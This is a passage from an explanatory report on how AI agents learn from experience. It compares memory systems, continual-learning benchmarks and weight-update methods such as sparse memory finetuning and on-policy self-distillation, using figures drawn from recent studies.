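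The agent also faced the same customers' problems repeatedly. *Learning on the Job* argues that it wasn't just storing answers, because the conversations varied and each model did better when it read the other's notes. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so the improvement shows that each could understand the other's notes. It doesn't show whether the notes would help with a new problem.

One result suggests that the notes helped very little across tasks. By the last tasks of the first round, the agent had rules from most of the others, yet its first-attempt success was statistically no better than without notes. The paper attributes this to each task depending on its own rule. If so, the benchmark couldn't have shown an agent applying a rule from one task to another, as a clerk might apply a rule about forklifts to a printer.

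All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They released their test software and data, so others can check the results, but they ran each version only once.

Even after up to three full corrections per task, Mistral Large failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, and Sonnet 5 failed 49. A clerk who had seen the right entries written out three times would probably do better. Part of the problem may be how Mistral Large wrote its notes. It passed an average of 28.9% of the tasks when it read Sonnet 5's notes, but only 23.7% on its last attempt with its own.

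That result also means that a company switching models could give its notes to the new one and avoid the loss Goedecke worried about.

### When the agent has the fact and doesn't use it

An agent can store a fact and still fail to use it. This failure is easy to overlook because people usually test a memory by asking about its contents. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, tested storage and use separately. For example, a user mentions a tree nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. The agent recommends one with almond flour, even though it answers correctly when asked directly about allergies.

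The benchmark contains 125 pairs of this kind. In one, a cat owner asks about using lilies, which are toxic to cats, in a table decoration. Li and colleagues placed each fact in the middle of a long series of unrelated chats. They tested six memory systems and several plain search programs, with GPT-5 mini writing all the answers. The systems recalled the facts in up to 100% of direct questions. On the indirect ones, the best memory system used the fact 14.4% of the time and the best plain search program 16.0%.

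The model had the necessary knowledge of almond flour and lilies. When the researchers put the relevant fact next to the question, it gave a suitable answer 84.0% of the time. The system failed earlier, when it chose which notes to give the model. A typical system converts notes and questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fetches the notes closest to the question. "Tree nuts" isn't close to "macaron", and only the model can connect the two, but it receives the notes after the search has finished.

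An accounts agent could fail in the same way. Its notes might include a rule to report discrepancies as small as $5 on bills from a certain supplier. If that supplier bills through a subsidiary with another name, the agent may not find the rule when it searches its notes for the name on the invoice.

The 16% figure comes from questions that are harder than usual for search by resemblance. Li and colleagues started with 1,000 candidate pairs and discarded 700 in which the fact resembled the question too closely. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from 2025, and a better one might check for allergies before recommending any food. One of the systems let the model search in up to fifteen steps, though, and the model still used the fact at most 7.2% of the time.

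A much simpler method worked far better. When the model maintained a short profile of the user that was always in its context, it used the fact 68.8% of the time.

### What summaries lose

Memory systems usually rewrite the conversations they store as summaries, lists of facts or networks of linked entries, which should make the information easier to use. *Memory Tax* (He et al.) compared 11 such systems with a program that searches the original history for relevant passages. CL-Bench, a benchmark for agents that learn across tasks, instead compares memory systems with using the full history.

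In the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, the 11 memory systems scored between 63% and 84%. This was far better than the 17.6% scored with no history, but worse than the 90.0% scored with plain search, which does almost nothing to the text. The memory systems also usually cost more. On the other two benchmarks, a few systems beat plain search, mostly by small margins.

Some of the loss happens when the system writes its notes. The researchers traced a sample of facts through the systems and found that one kept 98.4% of them intact and another only 72.6%. Other information survived but became harder to find, because the system had scattered it over several notes, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that it was less similar to the question.

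The losses can include instructions. *Learning on the Job* cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which a model that condensed its own context lost 60% of the facts and dropped constraints on its behaviour without warning. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a related problem, that a summary can score well on general recall after losing the one date or reference number that a later action needs. A note that a supplier "sometimes reissues invoices" doesn't give an accounts agent the reference number it needs to match a refund to a payment.

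Most of these tests concern facts about users. Tests of lessons from past work had mixed results. He et al. gave a small model notes from earlier tasks and found that condensed procedures could beat raw records on website tasks, but several kinds of notes did worse than raw records when the model used other software tools. A website task produces a long trail of clicks, most of them irrelevant next time, so there is more to gain from condensing it.

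### Notes that go out of date

An agent may still report every $5 discrepancy after the clerk's firm settles its dispute with a supplier, even though it has both a note of the dispute and an email about the settlement.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, looked for this mistake where search couldn't be the cause. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about past chats, with all the relevant evidence in its context, and it got 36 wrong. Judge models from two developers attributed 16 of the 36 errors to an old or incomplete version of the facts, although human reviewers tended to choose this cause less often. Those 16 errors affected only about 5% of all the questions, but better search wouldn't fix them.

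The problem grows when one fact depends on another. If a clerk calculates a payment plan from an expected refund, and the refund turns out smaller, the plan is wrong even if nobody mentions the plan again. Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of conversations in which a superficial reading leads to an outdated or wrong answer. Models given the whole conversation gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time. The conversations were at most about 15,000 tokens long, so a shortage of context space can't be the cause.

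The researchers then tried a memory that stores each fact with links to the facts it depends on. When a fact changes, the software marks every fact that depends on it for rechecking. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this memory reached 36.3% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative. It was still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, which is too often for a system that manages accounts. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the memory, so the gain may not be as large on other work.

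Rewriting notes to keep them tidy can do more harm than leaving them alone. If an agent rewrites its notes once a week and each rewrite preserves 97% of the content, only 45% of the original is left after six months. The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent succeeded 66.7% of the time. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and the agent's success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

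### Which of these faults better software could fix

The problem in the last example came from rewriting everything. The agent could have avoided it by adding or changing one entry at a time and keeping the old versions, as programmers do with code.

Much the same is true of summaries. Six months of the clerk's work takes up about 50 MB as text, so an operator can always keep the original. When He and colleagues let one memory system search the original chats as well as its own notes, its score rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above that of plain search. The original also preserves details that a summary leaves out because they don't yet seem important. In her fifth week, the clerk had no reason to make a note of the bill she was paying for the second time. Its importance became clear only when the refund arrived, and by then an agent with only its notes might have had no record of the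 payment.

The macaron problem looks manageable for one worker. If the clerk learns five things a day and each takes 40 tokens to write down, after six months she has 625 notes. These total 25,000 tokens, or 2.5% of a million-token context window. An agent could read all of them before every invoice, so it wouldn't depend on a search that might miss the right note. The profile in *Keep It InMind* worked on the same principle, but it scored 15 points lower than when the model was shown only the relevant fact. A model may also overlook one rule among 625.

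This solution stops working for a large organisation. A thousand workers who learned at the clerk's rate would produce 25 million tokens of notes in six months. Someone or something must then choose which notes an agent sees, without knowing everything that will turn out to matter. A search program with the language model's knowledge of the world could choose better, but it would cost much more to run. Better software probably won't remove this trade-off entirely.

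The gains from tracking dependencies suggest that outdated notes are partly a software fault. But an agent can't know about a change that nobody reports, whether the old rule is in its notes or in its model's weights. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their survey and found that researchers had focused more on collecting and retrieving information than on correcting or deleting it.

### Skill that resists being put into words

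Philosophers and psychologists use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people can't easily explain, such as the clerk's sense of which overdue notice is serious. If nobody can write such a skill down, Patel's saxophone students will never learn to play from written instructions.

However, people can sometimes explain more than they think. Kahneman and Klein's nurses couldn't at first name the signs they relied on, but those signs turned out to be describable. An agent also has an advantage over the clerk, because it can keep a full record of what it saw and did and doesn't have to rely on a description from memory.

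Epoch AI accepts that a summary loses much of how people do a task, and suggests keeping far more of the original experience in the context. The model could use idle time to look for connections in it. A developer could also train a set of keys and values directly, which would store the experience more densely than text. At 300 tokens each, 200 old overdue notices with their outcomes would take up 60,000 tokens, which fits in current context windows. If the serious notices can be recognized by the supplier's name or a slightly stiffer tone, a language model may well spot the pattern.

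None of the experiments above tested this. The banking agent learned rules that fit in a sentence, and the memory benchmarks used facts already stated in words. Two hundred examples may also be too few if the signs are subtle, or if the supplier that sends notices only before it stops deliveries has sent just two. People face the same shortage, and some of what feels like a sense for serious notices may be luck.

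Using examples also costs more than using a skill that has become automatic. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, reading all 60,000 tokens for every notice would cost 18 cents. That is cheap for a notice that could stop a delivery, but an agent with a hundred such skills might have to read 6 million tokens to find the one it needed. Reusing stored keys and values would lower the cost, and a developer could avoid most of it by training the weights so that the model responds as if the examples were in its context. Reading the examples first would also be too slow for a saxophonist or a robot.

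*When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to write better notes. The training, which was untested, would reward a model for notes that help it later and penalise long ones, so the model would learn to write and read notes together. It might find ways to record things that people can't easily express, but the proposal acknowledges that its notes could become very dense and hard to read. The office would then lose one of the main advantages of written notes, which is that a supervisor can check them for mistakes.

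## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

An agent's overall score doesn't show whether it learned from experience. If an agent assigns 100 invoices to accounts and gets 90 right, it may have learned the firm's rules as it went, or it may have needed only the ordinary accounting practice it knew from training. A rising score isn't proof of learning either, since the later invoices may have been easier. An agent can also learn a good deal while its score falls, if the work gets harder faster than the agent improves.

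A better test is to run the same agent on the same invoices twice, once letting it keep everything from earlier invoices and once resetting it before each invoice. The invoices are equally hard in both runs, so a consistent difference between the scores comes from experience. Stateful gain is the agent's score when it keeps its experience minus its score when it is reset.

### Measuring what experience adds

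Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this difference by the largest gain the agent could have made:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If an agent scores 0.40 without its past experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 25%. Dividing by the possible gain lets a tester average results from tasks with different scoring scales, but it can make an agent that starts badly look better than it is. An agent that goes from 0 to 0.25 also has a normalised gain of 25%, even though its final score is below the 0.40 the first agent scored without experience. An employer would want to know the final score as well.

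A large gain doesn't show what caused it. An agent with a memory system may do better because it has more text in its context, uses more computation, or can search documents that any agent could have had from the start. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends testing these explanations by comparing the agent with other versions that have the same model, tools and computing budget. One version might get the plain history and another a fixed set of documents. If the agent does just as well with the plain history, it has still learned, but the memory system has added nothing.

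The tasks must also contain something to learn. Most benchmarks consist of unrelated problems, so running them in sequence doesn't test learning. Asawa and colleagues require that the problems in a series share structure that a model can't know from its training, and that earlier problems provide information that helps with later ones. In many memory tests, the agent instead answers questions about a finished history it is given, which tests recall.

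An agent can learn a lesson and later lose much of it. Suppose a supervisor explains the forklift rule to an agent, and its accuracy on repair entries rises to 20 percentage points above that of a reset copy. Three months and several hundred other corrections later, it is only 5 points ahead, so it has kept a quarter of its gain. From a single test at the end, the tester would see the 5-point lead but couldn't tell whether the agent had forgotten the lesson or never learned it properly. The tester therefore has to measure the same skill before the lesson, right after it and again much later.

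When a rule changes, a tester can count how many invoices the agent gets wrong before it adjusts, and check that it still follows the rules that stayed the same. To see how widely the agent applies a lesson, the tester can give it the same forklift entry again, then a different forklift repair, then a printer repair. The banking experiment with 97 repeated tasks mostly tested the first case, where the agent gets the same task again.

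### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The benchmark that Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026 meets several of these requirements. It has six tasks in different fields, each a series of 12 to 120 problems with shared hidden structure. Conditions change, or appear to change, partway through each series. Two or three specialists checked whether each task was realistic and whether an agent could improve at it with experience. The researchers ran nearly every system through every task five times, usually changing the order of some problems.

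In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about products and reviews from Amazon. The data is in ten tables with abbreviated names, and the agent gets no guide to them. It may run up to 15 queries before answering each question. A correct answer after *q* queries scores 1 − *q*/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

One question is how many verified purchases there are in the electronics category. The electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, where a column called vrf marks verified purchases. An agent that remembers both names needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that needs three more queries to find them again scores 0.73. Other details are worth remembering too, such as that electronics prices are in cents while the other prices are in dollars.

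After 20 questions the database changes, much as a company's might after a software upgrade. A column with new electronics prices appears beside the old one. The dates of musical instrument reviews move to separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old entries disappear. Another table has "legacy" added to its name and loses some of its rows. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can write a valid query and still get an outdated answer.

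The best system on this task was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.55 with its history and 0.21 when reset before each question, a normalised gain of 44%. The same model with its plain history gained 25%. In that case, experience helped more by preventing complete failures than by saving queries, because the reset agent often scored zero on a question.

### Full histories compared with notes

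Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history did best over all six tasks, with an average normalised gain of 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues compared this simple method with several kinds of memory. In a notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and fetches the ten most relevant. ACE, which *Agentic Context Engineering* introduced, updates a playbook of lessons after each problem.

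| Model | How it keeps its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
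| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

ACE cost the most of any system and gained less than half as much as GPT-5.4 did with its plain history. Mem0 gained as much as the full history and cost almost the same. Its final scores were somewhat lower, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain histories beat dedicated memory systems, but these results support that only for ACE and the notepad.

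The more capable models didn't learn more. With full histories, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. This is a good reason to measure learning separately from ability, although nobody has explained why the larger models gained less.

The averages also combine very different results. Here is the normalised gain of Sonnet 4.6 on each task, calculated from its scores with and without its past:

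| Task | What the agent could learn | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | Growth rates for products and stores | 71% | 75% |
| Querying a database | What the tables and columns contain | 25% | 11% |
| Monitoring radio signals | Which channels exist, even when silent | 24% | 23% |
| Fixing bugs in two programs | Where the code is and how to test it | 23% | 8% |
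| Estimating survival from a disease | How patients' traits affect survival | 7% | 16% |
| Playing poker | How each opponent bets | 3% | −25% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the total gain for the full history. Without it, the average gain would be about 16%. Most of the notepad's overall deficit comes from poker, where the agent with notes won about a third as much as when it started each hand afresh. The two methods were much closer on the other tasks, so the result is weaker evidence against written notes than the overall ranking suggests.

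The disease task shows how a bad start can inflate the gain. An agent scores zero on this task if it predicts the current study's average survival rate for every group of patients. With its notepad, Sonnet 4.6 improved from −1.58 to −0.78 over the series, so its notes helped a lot, but its estimates were still worse than predicting the average every time. With its full history, it gained less but scored 0.76.

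The figures are approximate. The researchers ran each reset version only once per task, and the published margin of error, 3.6 percentage points for the top system, doesn't account for chance variation in that run. Some of the maximum scores are also unattainable. The maximum in the radio task requires the agent to report every channel from the first scan, but some channels hardly transmit until the last third of the series. The database maximum assumes the agent answers every question correctly without running any queries. A perfect learner would therefore gain less than 100%, so 25.4% somewhat understates how much of the possible learning took place.

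All the models were also from April 2026 or earlier. Later models did far better on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, so they may do much better here too.

### Lessons the agents drew wrongly or didn't use

In the sales task, an agent works for a furniture retailer with stores in New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Each year it sees the previous year's sales from one store and forecasts demand for five years ahead. It then gets one score for all 75 forecasts.

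After one round scored 0.945, an agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and changed its forecast to about 228 a year, with no growth. The next round scored almost the same, 0.936, but the agent decided that it had underestimated the product and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. Asawa and colleagues attribute this reversal to the agent giving recent observations more weight than what it had already seen of New York demand. A person might overreact in the same way, but a good forecaster would want several years of sales before changing a five-year trend so much.

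Another agent had the opposite problem and, as with the almond-flour macarons, didn't apply useful information it had met earlier. In the disease task, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies that recorded different facts. By the fifteenth problem, it had seen data on family history, education and memory tests. The study in that problem lacked those measurements, which defined 28 of the groups. The agent decided that the definitions came from another kind of study and didn't apply. It gave all 28 groups the same three survival rates and scored 0.005, when a perfect analysis would have averaged 0.162.

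Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into the gain on the first problem after a change and the gain on later problems. A system does well on the first problem if its old knowledge still applies, and on later ones if it adapts quickly. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most knowledge, while systems with full histories and Claude Code owed more of their gain to adapting. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing. These results rest on few problems. The database changes only once, so question 21 is the only test of whether anything carries over.

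Outside poker, too, accumulated experience can make agents perform worse. Ding and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's memories. The memories helped at first, but the agent eventually performed worse than it did with no memory. They also cite a benchmark in which this kind of harm showed up only when researchers controlled how often old lessons applied to new tasks. A test could miss the problem if it ends early or if its tasks have little in common.

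### Ladders of connected assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, has more realistic work but a weaker test of learning. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments for a particular role. The ladders cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law, healthcare and engineering. The agents work with real files, some of which conflict, and with 19 simulated applications that keep changes from one assignment to the next.

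One ladder concerns a team whose chip contains an old version of a publicly available processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then tests whether one of the chip's counters can be trusted, adapts the fixes to the old design, and obtains security approval for them. Finally, it writes a notice for customers who have bought the chips, including an older version of the chip that the agent hasn't seen before. Each assignment reuses findings or tests from earlier ones.

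The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and harness through all the ladders twice. In one run, the agent had a single attempt at each assignment. In the other, if the agent failed, the researchers told it which part of the marking scheme it had failed on, but not the exact mistake or the right answer, and let it revise its work once. The model's weights never changed, but the harness could carry notes and saved procedures from one ladder to the next.

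Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best. With feedback and a retry, it finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%) and passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments, up from 42.2% with a single attempt. The median improvement across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points and finished 23 ladders, up from 8.

### Why the ladder scores don't isolate learning

An agent that fails an assignment can't attempt the rest of the ladder, and all the later assignments count as failures. In its run with retries, Opus 5 attempted 378 of the 600 assignments and passed 286 of those, or 76%. Its overall score of 47.7% counts the other 222 as failures, so it is weak evidence of how Opus 5 would have done on them.

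Assignments also have an average of 27 requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. The average rises from about 19 on the first step to 37 on the last. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of meeting each requirement, it would pass 56% of assignments with 19 requirements but only 32% of those with 37. An agent could therefore improve with experience and still pass fewer assignments on later steps.

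Marking errors can have large effects for the same reason. In a sample, an AI grader agreed with human markers on 96.9% of individual requirements. That is good agreement, but it would still mean almost one disputed requirement in an average assignment. A ladder can end because the grader wrongly marks a single requirement as failed.

The agents got a second attempt along with the feedback, so the 5.3-point improvement doesn't measure learning from feedback alone. Some would have passed the second time without feedback. Each extra pass also opens another assignment, which the agent may pass for reasons unrelated to the feedback. To separate these effects, the researchers could give some agents a retry without explaining what went wrong.

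Among the agents that reach each step, the pass rate rises as the ladder goes on, but this may not reflect learning. With retries, the median agent passed 55% of the second assignments it reached and 80% of the fifth. *Continual Learning Exam* attributes the figures to two effects: agents carry forward experience from the steps they have passed, and they continue only on ladders where they have already done well. The second effect alone could produce a steep rise. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 90% chance of passing each assignment in half the ladders and a 30% chance in the other half. It will pass 60% of the first assignments. Most of the hard ladders then drop out, so its pass rate on the following steps will be 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

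The paper reports no run in which the researchers reset the agent. It describes resetting the harness before each ladder as a separate comparison, which would show how much the agent gains from what it kept from earlier ladders. A test of learning within a ladder would need a reset before each step. The benchmark can already start an agent at any step with the files from earlier steps, so a tester could give two agents the same files and let only one keep its memory. The files should be the same because 88 of the ladders refer back to earlier files, and an agent could do better just by having those files, without having learned anything.

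A reset would also help explain the large differences between harnesses. With retries, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may keep better notes, or it may help the models use their tools, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, an employer's choice of harness can matter a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

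### Longer jobs, worse feedback and changing weights

The ladders are short compared with a real job. Opus 5 spent an average of about half an hour on each, including those that ended early, and the series in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark have at most 120 problems. The accounts clerk didn't discover her double payment until month four, and neither benchmark tests whether an agent could connect a result with something it did three months and thousands of invoices earlier. Longer tests would cost more, and their designers would find it harder to check that the tests worked.

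The feedback is also more reliable than most workers get. Apart from occasional marking errors, nobody tells an agent that good work was bad, and no supervisor gives it a rule and then breaks it. The disease task comes closest to a misleading workplace, because its studies oversample some kinds of patient and the agent never sees its scores. No system did well on it. GPT-5.4 with its full history got the highest final score, about 30% of the maximum, but it did no better with that history than without it.

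The published results for both benchmarks come from models with fixed weights, so they can't show whether training on experience would work better than notes or a long history. Asawa and colleagues hope that other researchers will add methods that train on experience. Ding and colleagues cite one benchmark of long-term learning in which external memory did better than weight updates and forgetting grew as the interactions got longer. One comparison can't settle which approach is better, since there are many ways to update weights.

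The same basic test can work for those methods, but to reset the agent, the tester would have to restore its original weights as well as clear any notes. The tester would also have to measure abilities that the training wasn't meant to change. If an update raised an agent's accuracy on invoices by 20 points and lowered its accuracy on tax forms by 10, a test that contained only invoices would miss the drop.

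## Writing experience into the weights

An operator can add the forklift rule to a notes file in seconds, but writing it into the weights takes a training run, and the rule is then hard to remove. The operator therefore needs a good reason to choose the weights.

One reason is space. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares what a model stores when it reads with what it stores when it trains. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 KB of keys and values for each token it reads. In training, its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, had to absorb 15 trillion tokens:

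70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

This is 35 million times less. It is also about 400 times less than the token takes up as plain text, so the weights can't contain a transcript of everything the model has read. Training mostly keeps what recurs, so it is better for teaching a habit that helps with thousands of bills, such as comparing amounts as well as invoice numbers, than for storing the reference number of one refund. The figure is an average, though, and a model that trains many times on the same few pages can memorise much more of them.

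Trained weights also save time, because an agent whose training has already changed how it judges overdue notices needn't read 200 old ones first.

Finally, weights may store skills that text can't, as the strong claim requires. Experiments with small models have begun to test this and have also shown how much a model can lose during training.

### How new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. For tax forms it adds them, and the right answer is 2. For invoices it uses w₁ alone, and the right answer is 3. Earlier training has left both weights at 1, so the model gets tax forms right and invoices wrong.

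Now a developer trains the model on invoices alone. This raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on invoices. The model now gets invoices right, but its answer for tax forms has gone from the correct 2 to 4. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, it would get both right. Training on a mixture of invoices and tax forms would reach those weights, but training on invoices alone can't.

Mixing in old material, called replay, is the standard remedy. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount of old material grows as the model learns more. A modern language model has also been through several kinds of training, and each would need its own replay. Other remedies penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. The usual add-on is LoRA (low-rank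 adaptation). Instead of retraining a full table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, for example, LoRA can train two thin tables, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together, the thin tables contain 1.6% as many numbers as the full one.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a good example of forgetting from office material. The company trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on its own internal documents. It then tested what the model knew about the company and how well it still followed precise instructions:

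| Training | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone taught the model the most about the company but almost halved its ability to follow instructions. Mixing in chat data protected most of that ability but left less room in the training data for documents. Training with LoRA taught the model less about the company and still caused forgetting. Even training a related model on its own answers, which should have changed nothing, made it worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, and that these differences build up.

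The last row shows the model after a repair, in which Thinking Machines had the trained model answer ordinary chat prompts and used the original model to score every word of its answers. This restored most of what the model had lost, and an operator could alternate between learning and repair. But the repair needs prompts that exercise the damaged ability, so the operator has to know which abilities to protect. The model also still got 59% of the company questions wrong. An employee who could search the documents might have done better, and Thinking Machines reports no comparison with letting the model search them.

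### Changing only a few memory slots

If forgetting comes from shared weights, a developer could try to change only weights that other tasks rarely use. To try this, Lin and colleagues built a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen slots at a time and combines what they contain.

During training, the software then compares how often the model uses each slot for the new material with how often it uses that slot for general text. It changes only the slots that are unusually active for the new material. This is a little like how a search engine treats a word as important to a page if it is common there and rare elsewhere. When Lin and colleagues instead updated every slot the model had used, the model started forgetting again, because some of those slots help with grammar and other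 general work.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, changing at most 500 memory slots at each step. They measured forgetting with a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The model's score on these fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% when it learned about as much through the memory slots. In a second test, on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, training the memory slots again caused much less forgetting than the other methods.

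Every method still showed a trade-off between learning and forgetting. Larger or more numerous changes to the weights increased both, up to the point where the model broke down and did worse at both learning and retention. The memory slots made the trade-off less severe but did not remove it.

The model in this experiment trained on true statements, not feedback. The researchers gave it up to 64 paraphrases of each statement, because one sentence isn't enough for this kind of training. A supervisor's remark about forklifts could be taught the same way, since a language model can write the paraphrases itself. But the experiment didn't show that a model can learn a way of working, as opposed to a fact. The method also required a model built with memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds them to finished models. It also reports fast learning with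 little forgetting, whereas training all the weights taught the model little and badly damaged its reasoning.

### On-policy self-distillation step by step

Feedback at work is more often a comment on something the learner did than a list of facts. On-policy self-distillation is meant to make what a model learns from such a comment last beyond the session. *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) summarizes the aim as "make in-context learning permanent".

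Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe one version. Applied to the forklift, it would work like this:

1. The model does the task without help. It codes a forklift overhaul as a repair.
2. Feedback arrives. The supervisor writes that an overhaul which extends a machine's life counts as equipment.
3. The software shows the same model the task and the feedback, and then runs it over its original answer. The model writes nothing new. The software only records how probable each word of the old answer has become.
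4. The software compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave before it had the feedback.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the model without the feedback comes closer to the model with it.

Researchers call the model without feedback the student and the model with feedback the teacher, though both are the same network. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from its own answers and not from somebody else's. In symbols, training minimises

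Σₜ KL( p(· | task, answer so far) ‖ p(· | task, feedback, answer so far) )

The sum runs over every position t in the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next words, and it is zero if p and q are the same. The software keeps the teacher's side fixed during each update because otherwise the model could reduce the divergence by learning to ignore feedback.

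Suppose these are the probabilities at the point where the agent has to name a category:

| Next word | Without the feedback | With the feedback | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| repairs | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.3 |
| equipment | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.5 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.6 |

The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first, so for "repairs" it is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3. The divergence at this word is 0.58. The update makes "repairs" less likely and "equipment" more likely. At the words that give the date or the price, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities, so the log ratios are close to zero and these words have little effect on the weights.

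RLVR would have given this entry a single score, worth at most one bit of information, and GRPO couldn't have learned from it without other attempts to compare it with. Self-distillation scores every word of a single attempt. According to Thinking Machines, a longer answer provides more information in distillation but not in reinforcement learning.

The number of scores can overstate how much information the feedback contains. A 200-word answer gets 200 scores, but they all come from one sentence by the supervisor and what the model already knows about machines and accounts. The scores are valuable because they show where in the answer the mistake lies, which helps with credit assignment.

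Hübotter and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems, using the kind of feedback programmers get, such as an error message or a failed test. The model's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The method reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The model's average score on other tests, of following instructions, writing and general knowledge, fell from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with 41.8 after training with GRPO.

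Some of this advantage wouldn't carry over to office work. When the model failed at a problem but solved it in another attempt, the researchers included the correct solution in the feedback. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 48.3% with error messages and solutions, but 39.9% with error messages alone. An accounts agent seldom gets a second attempt at the same invoice, so it would usually have only the equivalent of the error message.

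### When the model misreads the feedback

The teacher is reliable only if the model interprets the feedback correctly. The clerk's supervisor changed "repairs" to "equipment" without explaining why, and several rules fit that change. A model might conclude that all forklift spending is equipment. Self-distillation would then train it towards that rule as strongly as towards the right one, and it would put the next tyre change in the wrong account. If the model had written the rule in its notes instead, the supervisor could have read it and crossed it out.

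Mistaken feedback causes the same problem, as does feedback that requires knowledge the model lacks. The results across model sizes fit this account. Self-distillation clearly beat GRPO with larger Qwen3 models, beat it only slightly with small ones, and did worse than GRPO with an older model of 1.5 billion weights. Hübotter and colleagues think this is because small models learn poorly from their context. If so, the method should work better with today's leading models than with any they tested.

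The teacher can also drift, since it shares the student's weights. When the researchers let the teacher change freely, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 50.6% when they held the teacher close to the original model.

Patel points out another difficulty. Once an answer has gone wrong, the teacher is scoring steps that all build on a mistake it would never have made. One proposed solution is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

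Real users' comments are harder to learn from than error messages. In slides, Hübotter describes training a model on 14,000 real conversations, using the user's next message as feedback, and claims that the model can tell which messages call for an update. This matters because many messages after a good answer just change the subject. But a user can also be wrong, or be trying to teach the model something harmful.

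### From notes about a game to weights

Dong and colleagues combine notes and weights in a method they call Online Experiential Learning. They tested it with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on two small text-based puzzle games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. Nobody tells the model the rules. It gets only the new map and messages, such as a notice that it has hit a wall.

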